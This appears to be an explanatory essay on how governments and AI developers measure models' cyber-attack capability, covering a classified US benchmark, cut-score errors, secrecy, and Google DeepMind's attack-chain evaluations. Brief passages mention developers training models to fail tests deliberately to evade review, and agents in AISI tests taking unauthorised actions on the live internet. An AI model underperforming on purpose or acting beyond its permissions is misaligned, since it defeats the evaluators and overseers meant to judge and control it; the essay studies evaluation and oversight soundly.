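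Unequal distortions matter less when the gap is large. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the agencies switched off the American companies' system-level safeguards, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals probably had little effect on either side's scores. Even a fairly large distortion wouldn't close the 44-point gap on ExploitBench. The claim that Kimi K3 trails the leaders at exploiting browser flaws is therefore well supported. In the middle of Booz Allen's index, six models are within about five points of one another, so a small distortion could reorder them.

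Decisions about open weights also require judging how capable a model is in absolute terms, because a model can be well behind the leaders and still be dangerous. AISI describes the risk from releasing the weights of highly cyber-capable models as "persistent and irreversible", since the developer can't withdraw the copies. Kimi K3 took over AISI's simulated company network in one attempt out of ten. If that were its true success rate against similar networks, an attacker who tried ten of them would have about a 65% chance of taking over at least one.

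## The US executive order's classified benchmark

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs security agencies to build a classified cyber benchmark and use it as an official threshold for deciding which AI models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then let the government examine those models before release. Booz Allen's index and AISI's gap estimates also inform governments, but no rule takes effect when a model reaches a particular score on them. Outsiders can read the order, but not the benchmark, the threshold or the results.

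### The text of Section 3

Section 3(a) of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". They also had to set the threshold for a covered frontier model.

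Section 3(b) directed them to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. Section 3(c) states that the section does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance of new models.

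The order doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities", so the construct is whatever the agencies decide to test. It is also unclear what the NSA's director decides. The sentence that gives the director "such a determination" follows a passage about setting the threshold, so the phrase could mean setting the threshold, deciding on each model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both.

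Under the executive order, the 30 days end when the developer plans to give the model to trusted partners, which could be weeks before anyone else can use it. News reports often describe the period as ending at public release.

Designation has a second use. Section 2 directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, among others, get access to covered models "where appropriate". The label therefore marks a model both as dangerous enough to examine and as potentially useful for defence, and these uses need different evidence. A test of exploit writing may identify a dangerous model, but a hospital needs a model that can find and repair weaknesses in its own systems.

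Breaking Defense (2026) points out that companies can't opt out of the NSA's oversight, even though most of the system is voluntary. Section 3(a) doesn't make a designation depend on the developer's consent, and the NSA could test any model that is already on sale. To test an unreleased model, though, the NSA needs the developer to provide access, so a developer that expects an unwelcome result can choose not to ask for a test.

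### What has happened since June

The government's strongest interventions came before the benchmark was due. On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls barred foreigners from using the models and effectively took them off the market. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that they were unavailable for 19 days. Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI, at the government's request, limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, then released the model broadly on 9 July.

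The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps made the programme "voluntary" in name only, because other companies had seen what happened to Anthropic. A White House official disputed this account of the GPT-5.6 release in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted". Neither episode can show whether the benchmark works.

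A White House official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline. On 4 August, officials went through it with selected companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House didn't plan to publish it, so only participating companies would learn the details. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

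Some of its contents have leaked. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either of the last two conditions. Officials also reportedly asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready to launch, not early versions. Testing models at this stage makes the results more relevant to the released product, but it leaves less time to act on them and does not address risks from a company's own use of a model during development.

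No public report has named a model that the NSA designated, or described what a designation led to. Outsiders therefore have no designations to compare with later attacks or other tests. On 27 August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models" but didn't say which companies had given it access. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that his remarks didn't establish that the programme was fully operational.

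### Who falls outside the programme

If Nolan's account is right, a model must meet all three conditions to be covered. The condition about state-of-the-art capabilities is relative to other models. Applied literally, it would cover the best model of 2026 but could miss an equally capable model in 2027, when better ones existed. The 2027 model would be less dangerous only if defences had improved by then.

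The closed-source condition depends on how a developer distributes a model, not on what the model can do. The White House told developers on the day of the August briefing that the programme would not include open-weight models, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). AISI had estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones at cyber tasks by only four to seven months.

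The exclusion may make little difference for Chinese models. The framework relies on cooperation from developers, and the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models. The NSA can also download open models and test them without permission. But the exclusion is harder to defend for American open models, which the administration wants the whole world to adopt. Review before release is most valuable for models like these, because the developer can't withdraw them afterwards.

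### How testers set a cut score

A yes-or-no designation requires a cut score, the lowest score that counts as a yes. Ability usually increases gradually, so there is rarely a natural place to set the cut score. Educational testers therefore rely on judgement and have developed methods to make it more systematic.

The Angoff method, which William Angoff described in 1971, is the best-known way to set a cut score. A panel of experts imagines a candidate who only just deserves to pass and estimates that candidate's chance of answering each question correctly. Suppose a cyber test had five tasks and the panel's estimates were 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. These add up to 3, so the cut score would be three tasks out of five. If the individual experts' totals ranged from two to four, the agencies would know that the cut score depended heavily on which experts they had asked.

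This works fairly well for a nursing exam because the panel has met many barely competent nurses, but nobody has comparable experience with barely dangerous AI models. Experts may also misjudge which tasks will be difficult for a model, as Irregular's experience with difficulty labels suggests.

The contrasting-groups method sets a cut score by giving the test to two groups, one already known to be competent and one known not to be, and choosing the score that best separates them. For AI, the competent group would be models that had already shown in other ways that they could help to cause serious harm, for instance by breaking into real hardened products in supervised trials. Very few such models exist. If officials instead chose the competent group by its scores on similar tests, the new cut score would only repeat the assumptions behind the old ones.

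### Errors near the line

Even a sensible cut score will misclassify some models. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the agencies have a large pool of cyber tasks and want to cover any model that could solve at least 60% of it. Model A could solve 55% and model B could solve 65%, so only model B should be covered. The agencies test each model on 100 tasks picked at random from the pool.

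| Cut score (invented) | Chance of wrongly designating A | Chance of wrongly missing B |
|---|---|---|
| 55 out of 100 | 54% | 2% |
| 60 out of 100 | 18% | 13% |
| 65 out of 100 | 3% | 45% |

Designating A is a false positive, and missing B is a false negative. Moving the cut score makes one error less likely but the other more likely. Models far from the cut score are much less likely to be misclassified. With a cut score of 60, the agencies would almost never designate a model that could solve 40% of the pool or miss one that could solve 80%.

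The share of designations that are wrong also depends on which models developers submit. Suppose the agencies test 40 models like A and 10 like B, with a cut score of 60. On average, they would designate about seven models like A and nine like B. Nearly half of the designated models would be false positives, even though the test classifies each kind correctly more than 80% of the time.

More tasks would reduce errors due to chance. With 400 tasks and the line still at 60%, each error rate would be below 3%. But more tasks wouldn't correct a score that is too low for some other reason. If poor tools lowered B's score by ten percentage points, B would perform like A. The agencies would then miss B 82% of the time with 100 tasks and more than 97% of the time with 400, because the larger test would measure the lowered score more precisely.

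David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that its AI agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with additional training and human expertise. Armadin sells AI-driven security testing, so it has reason to advertise such results. Still, if four weeks of work can raise scores that much, the NSA's testers could spend most of their review, which lasts at most 30 days, learning how to get a model's best performance.

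Where the cut score should be set depends on what a designation does. If it means only that the government examines a model for a few weeks, false positives do fairly little harm and a low cut score makes sense. They do more harm if, as Nolan reports, the developer's own employees have limited access to the model during the review. They would do much more if the critics are right that designation amounts to licensing, because a designated model can't in practice be released until officials are satisfied.

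### What secrecy protects

Keeping the tasks secret stops developers from training on them, so a high score is unlikely to come from memorised solutions. Secrecy also makes it harder for a developer to avoid scrutiny by deliberately getting a low score. If the developer knew the tasks, it could train its model to fail or refuse them while leaving the model's other hacking skills intact.

A classified test can also use better material, including material that would help attackers if it were published. The NSA collects foreign intelligence and defends military networks, so it could base tasks on attacks that no public tester knows about or on flaws that vendors haven't fixed.

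However, secrecy makes the testing more difficult. If Kosiba's "access" means using a model through the company's own service, the company might be able to record the tasks. Running the model on isolated government computers avoids this and also keeps the model off the internet. In AISI tests that gave models internet access, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, Nextgov reports. But an isolated test can't include real websites or real people for the model to deceive.

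These arguments don't apply equally to everything the government is withholding.

| What the government could withhold | Reason to withhold it | What outsiders can't check as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and solutions | Training to the test; help to attackers | Whether individual tasks are faulty |
| Kinds of attack covered | Might reveal intelligence priorities | Whether the test omits hardware, radio or deception |
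| Cut score | Developers might aim just below it | Whether the line is in a sensible place |
| Number of tasks and error rates | Little | How often designations are likely to be wrong |
| Designated models | Commercial confidentiality | Whether designations agree with other tests or later events |

The case for secrecy is strong for the first row but weak for the fourth. Disclosing, for example, that the benchmark has 300 tasks and gives the same result on 95% of retests would not help anyone cheat. Irregular and AISI keep many of their tasks private but still publish what the tasks cover and how models performed.

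Public test results may have become scarcer too. In June, the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office raised reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on leading models. CAISI published cyber assessments of two Chinese models in July, so any such instruction didn't cover every model. But without similar reports on American models, outsiders have less to compare the NSA's decisions with.

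### Public thresholds and outside assessors

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Representative Lori Trahan, another critic, wants a civilian agency to oversee the models. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* considers a government benchmark a stronger basis for review than President Biden's 2023 order. Measuring capability is better than relying on the amount of computing used in training, as earlier federal rules did. But the order only tells agencies to build a benchmark that identifies dangerous models, and outsiders cannot tell whether they have succeeded.

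De Mooy accepts that some technical details should remain classified but wants the government to publish the thresholds. For decades, the government kept its methods of assessment for export controls secret but published limits, such as the length of encryption keys, so that companies could work out their obligations. De Mooy argues that an AI developer should likewise be able to predict, before it finishes training a model, whether the government will review it.

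The comparison is imperfect because an engineer chooses the length of an encryption key, while developers discover much of a model's hacking ability only by testing the finished model. With a public capability threshold, they would know what kind of result triggers a review, but not whether their next model will produce it. They do know training compute in advance, and De Mooy suggests a public screen based on it alongside the classified tests. De Mooy also recognises that developers can stay under a compute limit and then improve a model cheaply, so the screen would need other triggers.

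De Mooy also proposes written reasons for each decision and a right of appeal to another authority. Appeals would help correct false positives but not false negatives, because developers would not appeal when the NSA wrongly cleared their models. Catching false negatives requires someone to retest models that scored just below the threshold.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges whether models meet it, with no outside validation to catch errors. The order requires the director to consult other officials, but that is not the same as having someone check the test. The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and relevant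 staff, and they don't depend on money from AI companies. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

Such assessors could carry out most of the checks that validity theory requires without revealing any tasks. They could check which kinds of attack the benchmark omits, have a second panel set the cut score independently, and measure how often repeating the test changes the result. They would be less independent of the NSA than of the companies, though, because the NSA is part of the department that would appoint them. Publishing an unclassified summary of their findings would make unfavorable ones harder to ignore.

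*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare, focuses more on power than on measurement. It describes the framework as a de facto licensing system and asks which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question also matters for validity, because AISI's tests are one of the few independent checks on the NSA's judgement. In a longer piece for the Center for American Progress, Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure and allow companies to go to court. Better measurement wouldn't remove the need for these safeguards, because officials could ignore even a perfectly accurate benchmark.

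### Several kinds of evidence

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, relies on developers to assess their own models. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act identifies mainly by whether their training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> operations. These can include open-weight models.

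Signatories must always consider cyber offence, which the Code describes as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including by making attacks much easier for less skilled people and automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws. A benchmark score alone isn't enough, and developers must also gather information such as incident data, model how harm could occur, estimate its likelihood and severity, and keep monitoring after release. The Code's examples of suitable tests include red-teaming, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people. Evaluations should be valid and reproducible, and independent outside evaluators must normally take part.

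This fits construct validation better than a single cut score does, because one kind of evidence can reveal errors in another. What developers must assess is less secret under the Code, but public results aren't guaranteed. Developers send full reports to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary.

The Code's main disadvantage is that signatories define their own risk levels. Two companies could test equally capable models and reach different decisions, whereas the NSA can give every model the same tasks and apply the same threshold. Shared thresholds could make companies' decisions more consistent, and in February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published an account of thresholds that AI companies share. But companies that agree on a definition can still disagree about what meets it. For example, they might disagree about how many hardened systems count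 as "many" under OpenAI's Critical threshold.

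## Google DeepMind's tests built from attack chains

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) sets out an approach for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that starts with how attacks unfold instead of averaging results across a collection of tasks. Testers find the steps that take attackers the most effort and test whether a model makes those steps easier. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues observed that a company can't tell from a high score on a reverse-engineering puzzle which defences to invest in. Their main worry is that AI could greatly reduce the work in stages of an attack that have needed months of expert effort, so that many more people could carry out the attack.

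Google DeepMind compares its method to measuring inflation, where statisticians track the price of a basket of goods. It would track the cost to attackers of a "basket of cyber goods", a set of typical attacks. The basket is a formative index, so its makers have to justify which attacks they include and how much weight each one gets.

### Filling the basket

An attack chain is the series of stages that an attack goes through. Rodriguez and colleagues used a seven-stage version from the defence company Lockheed Martin. To choose typical attacks, they studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyber attacks, including the use of Google's Gemini models by known hacking groups from over 20 countries. They also drew on breach records from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and on a public database of major incidents.

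They looked for attacks that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI, and settled on seven types:

- phishing
- malware
- denial of service
- intercepting communications
- SQL injection (slipping database commands into a website's input fields)
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting (planting malicious code in a web page that other people view)

Choosing attacks that AI is likely to help with makes sense for an early warning, but the seven types chosen don't represent cyber attacks in general. They also overlap. Phishing often delivers malware, for example, so an index that added up all seven could count the same improvement twice.

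### Which stages cost the most

Rodriguez and colleagues picked 13 very damaging attacks from 2010 to 2023, including the WannaCry ransomware and the SolarWinds espionage campaign, to find which stages took the most time and money. Ten offensive security experts at Google each took two attacks and estimated a range for the working days and direct expenses a typical Google security expert would need to repeat each stage without AI. They then reviewed one another's work.

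The researchers priced the experts' time at $500,000 a year. They called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's total resources. This definition is generous, because seven equally expensive stages would each take about 14% and all count as bottlenecks.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Bottleneck in | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 7 attacks | 19% | $44,800 |
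| Weaponization | Prepares the malicious program or exploit | 9 | 36% | $206,700 |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 4 | 8% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to make it run | 4 | 10% | $19,300 |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 2 | 3% | $8,300 |
| Command and control | Sends instructions to the infected machines | 3 | 6% | $17,300 |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 5 | 18% | $525,000 |

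Weaponization has the largest average share of cost, but the last stage has the highest average cost in dollars. The difference comes from SolarWinds, without which the last stage's average drops from $525,000 to $16,500. If the averages cover all 13 attacks, the last stage of SolarWinds cost about $6.6 million. Averaging shares weights every attack equally, but one very expensive attack can dominate an average in dollars, so even this method requires choosing weights.

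The shares also limit how much AI could save by improving a single stage. An attack's total cost is the sum of the costs of its stages, so a model that made weaponization free would cut the total by 36% on average. Making reconnaissance free as well would bring the saving to 55%. A collapse in costs would usually require savings at several stages.

However, the effort a stage takes an expert is a poor guide to whether it will stop an amateur. A stage that a Google expert would finish in a day may block someone who can't write an exploit at all. Rodriguez and colleagues reasonably assumed the same skilled attacker throughout so that they could compare estimates across attacks, but this makes the ranking more informative about well-staffed groups than about novices, whom AI might help most.

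### The tasks and first results

After identifying the bottlenecks, the researchers chose 50 private CTF tasks from Pattern Labs (now Irregular) that tested the relevant skills. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash could run up to 30 commands per task and solved 11 of the 50: both trivial tasks, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. Rodriguez and colleagues judged that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

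Google DeepMind published success rates for four skills. The counts below are the ones that fit those rates and the total of 11 out of 50, assuming each task belongs to one group.

| Skill | Success rate | Implied count |
|---|---|---|
| Operational security (staying hidden) | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Reconnaissance | 11% | 1 of 9 |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6% | 1 of 16 |

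These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show what a profile adds and how easy it is to read too much into one. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that existing tests neglect evasion and related skills, in which AI "shows significant potential". They also suggested that the 40% score may arise because these tasks depend less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands. In that case, the score partly reflects the format of the tasks. The groups of tasks may also have differed in difficulty.

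The researchers say that operational security, or staying hidden, matters mainly in later stages such as installation and command and control. Those two stages account for less than 10% of the estimated cost of an average attack. Yet 15 of the 50 tasks seem to test operational security, and only nine seem to test reconnaissance, the second most common bottleneck. The tests therefore cover the bottlenecks, but not in proportion to their cost.

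With the attack chain, readers can also see an omission that a plain CTF score wouldn't show. The basket of attacks includes phishing, but the delivery-stage tasks don't cover deceiving anyone. Readers can then look for other evidence about that step.

Rodriguez and colleagues had also planned a "cost differential score" to show how much a model reduces attackers' costs. They published success rates and a chart of possible savings by stage, but not this score. CTF results can't provide it because they don't compare people working with and without the model.

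### Google's cyber threshold in 2026

Google also defines its threshold for cyber risk by what attackers could do with a model's help. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches "Cyber uplift level 1" if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls this a Critical Capability Level, but testing the model alone cannot establish expected harm. OpenAI's thresholds, by contrast, mostly describe what the model itself can do.

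Google deals with this in two steps. It first sets an "alert threshold", which may draw on test results and expert opinion and which a model should reach before the critical level. It then assesses more closely any model that reaches the threshold. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an analysis of the safety information published with Gemini 3.1 Pro, reports that the model reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level.

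A false alarm at this stage leads only to an investigation. But if Google decides that the model is still far from the critical level, it may change the alert threshold. The change could correct a badly set threshold or suppress an inconvenient alert, and outsiders couldn't tell which without seeing Google's reasoning. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, objects that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The April 2026 version of the framework added a lower tier of "tracked" capability levels for some risks, but not for cyber.

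Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) follows the same order of work as the 2025 framework. Its cyber chapter starts with threat models, which describe how attackers could use the model, then assesses the model against the critical level and covers outside testing. A separate chapter covers safeguards. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Google first released Argon to selected defenders through its Fairwind Program. Limiting who can use a model reduces expected harm without changing the model's test scores, and Google's framework explicitly takes the size of a release into account.

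Google still uses single benchmarks to promote its models. The Culled Criterion's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that Carbon, a cyber model announced in late October, scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro with its safeguards off. That result is relevant to defenders looking for flaws in browser engines, but it covers only part of one kind of attack.

### A chain of four steps

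This table shows how a test result could become an estimate of harm, using the example of an attacker who wants to steal a company's customer records. All the numbers are invented.

| Chance of success (invented) | Without AI | AI helps with step 2 | AI helps with step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trick an employee into revealing a password | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2. Reach the server that holds the records | 20% | 40% | 20% |
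| 3. Avoid being stopped by the security team | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4. Copy the records out | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Whole attack | 4% | 8% | 5% |
| Average of the four steps | 50% | 55% | 55% |

If each percentage is the chance of completing a step once the earlier steps have succeeded, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is their product. AI adds 20 percentage points to one step in both cases, so the average across steps is the same. But helping with step 2 doubles the whole attack's chance of success, while helping with step 4 raises it by only a quarter.

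The expected harm also depends on how often people try:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × loss per success

Suppose there are 1,000 attempts a year and each success costs the victim $1 million. Help with step 2 raises the expected loss from $40 million to $80 million. If the attack also becomes cheap enough that attackers make 1,500 attempts, the expected loss rises to $120 million. A test of the model might provide evidence about the 40%, but it can't measure the number of attempts or the loss from each success.

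As with rankings of models, the estimated change in risk is more reliable than the estimated total. If AI doesn't affect steps 1, 3 and 4, errors in the estimates for those steps don't change the finding that the attack becomes twice as likely to succeed, but they do make the estimated loss in dollars wrong. Google's threshold is about severe harm, so knowing that a risk has doubled isn't enough to tell whether a model has reached it.

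### Linking the steps

The steps of a real attack are rarely independent. A company that makes its server hard to reach probably also has a good security team. Suppose half of the companies in the example are weakly defended and half well defended, and the attacker picks one at random.

| Invented example | Weakly defended | Well defended | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 without AI | 35% | 5% | 20% |
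| Step 2 with AI | 65% | 15% | 40% |
| Step 3 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Whole attack without AI | 12.6% | 0.2% | 6.4% |
| Whole attack with AI | 23.4% | 0.6% | 12.0% |

The averages for steps 2 and 3 are the same as before, but the attack now succeeds 6.4% of the time without AI instead of 4%, because the two steps tend to be easy at the same companies. Multiplying averages understated the risk and didn't show that nearly all the successful attacks are against weakly defended companies.

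Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using a Bayesian network, which can handle such links. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which ones influence others. Each quantity has a table of probabilities that depend on whatever influences it. In the example, the quality of a company's defences would have arrows to both steps 2 and 3. Analysts can also update the probabilities with new evidence. If an attacker without AI has reached the server, the chance that the company is weakly defended rises from 50% to 87.5%.

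Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley argue that many companies' thresholds rely on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios and are only weakly linked to evidence. They want thresholds to be quantitative, even when the numbers are uncertain, so that people can tell when a model is approaching one. In a case study of phishing, they consider how AI affects the realism of messages, the choice of targets, the attacker's infrastructure and the volume of attacks, and how it helps defenders.

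A Bayesian network needs many probabilities, though. If four yes-or-no factors influence a step, someone has to supply 16 probabilities, one for each combination. Trials such as the university phishing experiment can provide a few of them, but there is much less data on how often attackers evade a security team. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that Bayesian networks have important limitations, and they don't propose a definitive threshold. Their proposal therefore offers a way to organise evidence, but a company can't yet use it to decide when to withhold a model.

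### Asking experts for the missing numbers

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has developed a systematic way to estimate risk when there is no data. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) uses expert judgement to link benchmark results to risk estimates, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) makes this one step in a larger method.

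The larger method breaks a risk scenario into quantities, such as the chance that an attack succeeds, and pairs each with an indicator, such as a benchmark task. Experts consider what else a model could probably do if it can do the task, and which obstacles this would remove for an attacker. They estimate the quantity for several levels of model capability. For the invented attack, they might estimate that step 2 succeeds 25% of the time with a model that solves only easy network tasks and 40% of the time with one that solves hard ones.

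The experts follow a procedure called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each answers a series of questions designed to reduce overconfidence, giving a best guess and a range.

This inference from puzzles to real attacks is doubtful in any cyber score. Expert elicitation doesn't remove the doubt, but it makes people state the inference as a number with a range, which others can challenge. SaferAI's researchers answer the criticism that elicitation is subjective by arguing that the links between capability and risk are too complex for a direct formula, and that the nuclear industry also relies on expert judgement. The comparison is only partly fair, because nuclear engineers have decades of records on how often parts fail. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* calls its estimates of harm from biological and similar threats "highly uncertain", but considers them useful for deciding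 which scenarios to prioritise.

Small errors also build up along a chain. Multiplying four estimates that are each typically off by a factor of 1.5 gives a result that is typically off by a factor of about 2.3 if the errors are unrelated. If all four are off in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of about five. Experts with similar backgrounds may well share mistaken beliefs, which averaging their answers won't correct. All ten experts in Google DeepMind's cost survey worked at Google.

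Saturation is also a problem for this method. If the highest capability level the experts consider is solving the hardest tasks in Cybench, all the strongest models of 2026 reach it, and the method would give them the same estimate however much they differ. The experts would have to choose a harder indicator and start again.

### Attacks that were too expensive to happen

Records of past incidents include only attacks that someone thought worth attempting. Suppose it costs $50,000 to break into a small firm and steal $10,000. Few criminals would bother, so the attack would rarely appear in incident databases. If AI reduced the cost to $5,000, the attack would become profitable against thousands of firms, but a basket of attacks built from past incidents might not include it. Google DeepMind's cost survey is especially likely to miss such attacks because the researchers deliberately chose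 attacks with exceptionally high impact.

The most recent attack in Google DeepMind's survey was from 2023, and the survey's cost estimates assumed a skilled human attacker working without AI. Jackson and colleagues describe two later incidents that show how quickly such a record can become outdated. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations in a month. By that November, Anthropic had found that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign.

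Rodriguez and colleagues expected attackers to adapt and planned to keep updating the basket. Their 12,000 instances of attempted misuse should also give earlier warning than records of successful attacks, although Google probably sees much more of how people use Gemini than of how they use other companies' models. Even with updates, the basket would lag somewhat behind what attackers are doing.

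Testers can try to anticipate attacks that nobody has tried yet. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to map out specific ways of misusing a model and find the bottlenecks where AI could help attackers. These scenarios can include the newly profitable attack on small firms. But nobody will have records of what that attack used to cost or how often it succeeded, so the estimates will depend even more on expert judgement.
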